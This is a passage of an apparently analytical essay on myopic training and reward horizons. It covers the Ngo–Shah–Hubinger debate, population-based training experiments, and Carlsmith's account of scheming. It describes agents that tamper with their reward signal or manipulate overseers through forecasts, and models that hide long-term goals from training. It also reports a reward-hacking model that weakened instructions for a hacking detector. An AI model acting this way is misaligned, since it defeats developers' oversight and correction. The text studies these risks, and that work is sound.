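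The Qwen-3 models had further training after next-word prediction, so the results don't isolate the effect of next-word prediction. Rhyme planning is good evidence that short-horizon scores can produce models that prepare for later outputs. But a plan for a rhyme lasts only until the end of the line, so it provides little evidence about whether those models have lasting goals.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

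In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes reinforcement learning much harder without a clear gain in safety. He defined myopic training as training with γ = 0 on an overseer's approval of each action. Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, also safety researchers, replied to his argument.

Ngo argues that to supply the foresight in myopic training, the overseer has to understand in advance whatever methods the agent is supposed to learn, and may need to be considerably more intelligent than the agent. If an agent sends an email, for example, an overseer in ordinary RL can give no reward at first and wait to see from the reply whether the email was any good, but in myopic training the overseer has to decide on the reward immediately.

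Shah replies that someone has to make the forecast, because nobody can wait a hundred years to score an action. If developers can't trust the agent to pursue what people consider good, the overseer should make the forecast. Shah expects help from methods that make the overseer more capable than the agent, such as having AI systems debate an action in front of a judge. Ngo's argument is stronger for tasks like the email, where a trustworthy result arrives quickly. Shah's is stronger where results come late or the agent can fake them, but it depends on oversight methods keeping up with the agent.

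Ngo's next step is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. A designer can always convert it into a reward for ordinary RL:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max_a′ M(s′, a′)

Suppose γ = 0.9, fetching boxes has an approval of 5, and the best action in the next state has an approval of 4. The converted reward for fetching is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. Ordinary RL adds back the discounted value of the next state, 3.6, which restores the original approval of 5. The same actions are best under both methods, so Ngo concludes that anyone who can supply good approval could supply good rewards instead.

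Shah accepts the conversion but sees no point in it, because the approval already indicates how good each action is and the conversion makes the agent work that out again. Another participant in the discussion objected that the argument proves too much, since even a random score for every action converts into some reward function, and nobody expects an agent that follows random scores to seek power.

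The equivalence also requires that the agent can't interfere with the signal, as Ngo acknowledges. With γ = 0.9, if the overseer mistakenly adds 100 to an approval ten steps ahead, the conversion subtracts 90 from the reward one step earlier, and nothing before that changes. But if the agent tampers with the signal to add the 100 itself, the conversion subtracts nothing. Ordinary RL then raises the credit for the first step towards the tampering by about 35, while myopic training doesn't raise it. The conversion therefore fails when the agent can tamper with the signal, which is the case MONA is meant for.

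Ngo thinks that case is rare because an agent is unlikely to stumble on a way to alter its training code. In Ngo's view, an agent that does alter it probably already intended to, and developers should worry about where that intention came from. This argument is plausible for breaking into the training system but less convincing for softer hacks. In Farquhar and colleagues' coding task, an agent trained with ordinary RL learned the trivial-test trick within a few hundred training steps.

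### Can the overseer's forecast be manipulated?

Ngo also argues that a myopic agent can manipulate its overseer through the overseer's own forecasts. He imagines an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book. The agent's planned book contains pro-AI propaganda, so the prediction does too. The overseer reads the prediction, is swayed a little and approves the first paragraph more strongly. Training then reinforces a plan to manipulate the overseer, although no single paragraph could manipulate the overseer on its own.

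An overseer might avoid this by predicting the book only in outline. Ngo answers that such an overseer also couldn't reward useful plans that depend on detail. To approve the right bolt for a rocket months before launch, the overseer must foresee how the agent will use it. Engineering usually requires more precision than persuasion, so he expects that any forecast good enough to train a capable engineer could also convey propaganda.

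Ngo's argument is a serious objection to basing approval on forecasts that reproduce the agent's future output. It is weaker against the safest method, in which overseers forecast how they would finish the job themselves, but this method rules out useful plans that the overseers couldn't complete. The argument therefore shows a conflict between safety and capability, and it is a decisive objection to myopic training only if developers insist on an agent as capable as ordinary RL could produce.

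Shah's main defence is that a small error in a long-horizon reward can make a catastrophic plan score highest, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely to. His example is an agent in a boat-racing game that circled endlessly to collect points. A person judging each action wouldn't have approved of the circling. Shah grants that a person handing out rewards would probably have prevented it too, but thinks people are better at approving actions than at setting rewards. Ngo objects that an overseer who approves whatever leads to more berries will approve of gaining power if that does.

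Turner, who developed the power-seeking theorems, agreed with Shah, arguing that many separate approvals would have to fit together to produce a dangerous plan. Ngo replied that the approvals are not separate, because the same overseer gives them all on the same grounds.

Shah's view is stronger if the overseer's errors are independent, and Ngo's is stronger if they share a cause. Suppose a dangerous plan has ten steps and the overseer has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each one. The chance that all ten are approved is one in ten billion if the errors are independent, but one in ten if a single mistaken belief causes them all. Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approvals in Camera Dropbox, so their experiment tested the easier case of independent errors.

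### Training by imitation

Hubinger's reply uses no forecasts of the agent's behaviour. The overseer works out its own best answer, and training rewards the agent for matching it. The overseer may think hard about the consequences of its own answer, but it never evaluates the agent's answer, so the agent gains nothing by making its actions look good. In Hubinger's version, the overseer is a person who can consult many copies of the model, which is meant to make the answers worth copying.

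Ngo accepted that his manipulation argument doesn't apply to imitation, but doubted that imitation could compete with other methods. A system that perfectly imitates a far-sighted planner does everything the planner would do, including harmful things. Hubinger says that an imitator may still differ internally from an agent pursuing the planner's goal, since only the imitator would copy the planner's quirks. Others asked which feature of training would select for the imitator, but got no clear answer. Next-word training raises the same problem because it rewards imitating people who have long-term goals.

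Imitation thus resolves Ngo's concern about incentives, but it doesn't settle what the agent ends up wanting. Ngo and Shah agreed that myopic training isn't particularly likely to produce myopic thinking, and Hubinger, who cared more about the thinking than the training, found it plausible that non-myopic training could produce myopic thinking. If approval reflects long-term results, an agent that can work out those results will earn more approval, so training rewards long-range thinking even when the training horizon is short.

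However, an agent can plan far ahead without having long-range goals. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares only about immediate reward, and a user who wants to make a billion dollars legally within a year. The user can't devise a plan but can recognise a good next step. The AI's best way to earn reward is to keep suggesting good next steps, so its suggestions serve a long-term goal that it doesn't care about. The example assumes that the user can tell a legal, workable step from one that only looks like it.

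### When selection brings the future back

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that a training process can be far-sighted even when its learning algorithm uses γ = 0. They tested whether learners trained on immediate reward would change their own future inputs.

In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did on the previous step:

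| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so a discounted agent gains from it when γ is above 0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect. Defection is the intended behaviour here, because an agent that cooperates gives up reward to improve its own future situation.

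A simple learning algorithm with γ = 0 almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's score was its reward on the last step before the replacement. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated, even though the reward function and γ had not changed.

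A learner's last reward depends partly on its previous action, so copying the high scorers can spread cooperation. Yet cooperation appeared even when replacement took place after every step, which left no time for an investment to pay off between replacements. Krueger and colleagues suggest a second cause. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago as well, so cooperators tend to have high scores. They tested each cause separately:

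- **A longer timescale.** They replaced the copying with an outer algorithm that maximised total reward over several steps. Cooperation appeared, but only when the interval was longer than one step.
- **Correlation.** They ran Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time.

The Q-learning result comes from averaging each action's reward over the possible previous actions. If the previous action were equally likely to be either one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that usually repeats itself mostly gets 0 for cooperating twice and −0.5 for defecting twice, so cooperating can look just as good. Some agents were still cooperating after 50,000 steps when their runs began with the agent having just cooperated and holding one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without this start, the agent always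 defected.

The other test was a prediction task. The learner predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, so zero is the best guess for each. If its guess for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. A guess just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the first number from 1 to about 1.25, but it can reduce the total error by removing the later error on the second. Population-based training often distorted the guesses in this way, while ordinary training did not.

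The remedy, context swapping, moves the learners around a set of identical environments after every step, so the benefit of a learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner comes next. This reduced cooperation to near the level seen without population-based training, although up to 20% cooperation remained with ten learners and replacement after every step. No Q-learning run settled on cooperation when context swapping was used.

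The remedy, context swapping, failed in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. The recommender tried to predict clicks while its choices changed readers' interests and affected which readers stayed. Population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed the readers faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so it was the better learners that exploited their influence on readers. Context swapping made no significant difference to the change in readers. The researchers think it is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment become increasingly different, so a good recommender for one audience is wrong for another.

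These learners are tiny, and the agent in the dilemma has a single adjustable parameter, so the experiments don't show how often the problem would arise in a large model. But they are strong evidence that setting γ = 0 in the learning algorithm doesn't guarantee a short horizon for the whole training process.

### Outer loops in ordinary practice

Few developers copy parameters between learners as population-based training does, but most make choices based on how trained models perform. A team may train several versions of an agent, test them on long tasks and keep the most successful. Even if every version learned from one-step rewards, the team's choice depends on results many steps later. Searching over learning rates and other settings has a similar effect, though Krueger and colleagues note that most such methods can't select the learned parameters directly.

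When a recommender system is retrained on user data, its recommendations affect the people whose clicks will train the next version, so it can make its future task easier by making its users more predictable. Retraining doesn't necessarily reward this influence. But if the company keeps whichever version has the best metrics after a month, it selects for influence that improves those metrics within the month.

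Carlsmith also describes an outer loop that is harder to avoid, in which researchers try different learning algorithms and continue with those that work. He considers this selection pressure too weak to matter much compared with the training updates. A rough calculation supports his view, since choosing the best of ten models provides at most about 3.3 bits of information, while a training run makes a great many updates. But a single choice is enough to select an unwanted habit if one of the ten models already has it and scores better because of it.

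A laboratory that trained its agents with MONA's one-step approval and then released whichever earned the most over month-long tasks would partly restore the incentive that MONA had removed. Choosing agents by the overseer's approval would avoid this, but the laboratory would lose its best evidence of whether they work.

### Long episodes and distant goals

Carlsmith's report is about "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the episode. Carlsmith therefore defines the "incentivized episode" as the period over which training penalises a model for ignoring consequences. This period can be longer than the unit engineers call an episode, as the work by Krueger and colleagues shows, but not longer than the training run, since no update can depend on events that haven't happened yet.

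A model trained on short episodes may still acquire a longer-term goal. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. A model that wants coins within ten minutes and one that wants coins for all time may earn the same reward, in which case the reward can't distinguish them. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which never selected for concern about the next trillion years but produced some people who have it.

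Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely. With month-long episodes, training still penalises a model that gives up reward within the month for something later. But the model gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and understands them better, so less has to change before it pursues a goal beyond the month. He also suspects that a model trained to care about a month would more readily extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to care about five minutes, but admits he can't justify this.

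Short episodes don't remove the risk if the feedback aims at long-term results. A company that wants an AI to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year for each reward, but it can reward actions that look likely to raise the profit, much as MONA's overseer would. The AI may learn to please the assessor, or it may come to care about the profit itself, in which case its goal extends beyond the episode. Carlsmith gives two reasons for concern. First, how far ahead the model learns to think depends on how far ahead the assessor looks, not on the length of the episode. Second, assessments are less precise than results. An assessor may be unable to tell a plan that brings profit from one that also does great harm to others, so training may instil a goal that favours either kind of plan.

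Current chatbot training already combines short-horizon rewards with concern for long-term consequences to some extent. A developer rewards a model for single responses but wants it to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years.

The argument qualifies the case for MONA, since approval for foresight could create the long-term goals that a short horizon seems to exclude. It is also speculative, because Carlsmith presents several steps as intuitions and reports no experiment that varies the length of the episode or the aim of the feedback. One precaution would be to ask overseers to look only as far ahead as the task requires. Carlsmith thinks AI systems without long-term goals could do much safety research, such as finding bugs or running short experiments.

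### Evidence from recent language models

A 2026 post, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, applies the question to models that have come to value reward for its own sake. Such a model might care only about reward in the current episode or about reward for every copy of itself. For near-future models of this kind, the post gives a 55% probability that they care only about the current episode, 25% that they care about other episodes and hide it to protect their goals from training, and 20% that they care about other episodes without hiding it.

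Much of the reasoning depends on whether episodes affect one another. Suppose a model cheats on a task, and a separate episode then rewards it for an honest confession. A model that cares only about the current episode confesses. One that cares about later episodes may stay silent so that developers don't close the loophole, and so lose the reward. Training can correct the second model only because the two episodes are connected. When episodes are fully isolated, a model loses little reward by caring about other episodes, so training may not remove that concern. Outer loops may even favour a model that hides it, since such a model has a reason to pass the developers' tests and reach deployment.

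Little evidence supports these estimates. The main example is a model that researchers had trained to hack rewards. When asked to write instructions for a detector of reward hacking, it weakened them, although nobody would use the detector on that episode. This is consistent with the model optimizing for later episodes, but it is only one transcript, and a model trained to hack rewards can't establish what ordinary training produces.

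Another approach is to ask models about delayed rewards. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues found in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) that language models discount three to eight times less steeply than people do. On a hyperbolic curve, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days at the human rate they cite, and after more than 200 days at the models' rates.

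Those answers are a poor guide to what a model pursues. In a second test, models had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time, yet a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose the larger one about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. The strongest models tested got 95% to 100% right. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also make the small model favour long-term answers by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which multiplied the odds of one by about 3.4. The patience shown in its answers can therefore change without any change in the training horizon.

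None of these studies trained copies of one language model on different horizons and then compared how far ahead their goals extended. Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon, but they measured hacking within a task. Researchers could test this directly by training one copy with one-step credit and another with full-episode credit, then giving both a choice like the one Krueger and colleagues used, in which giving up reward now increases the reward in the next episode. To distinguish a lasting goal from a habit, they would also need to change which action helps the later episode and see whether the model's choice changes with it.
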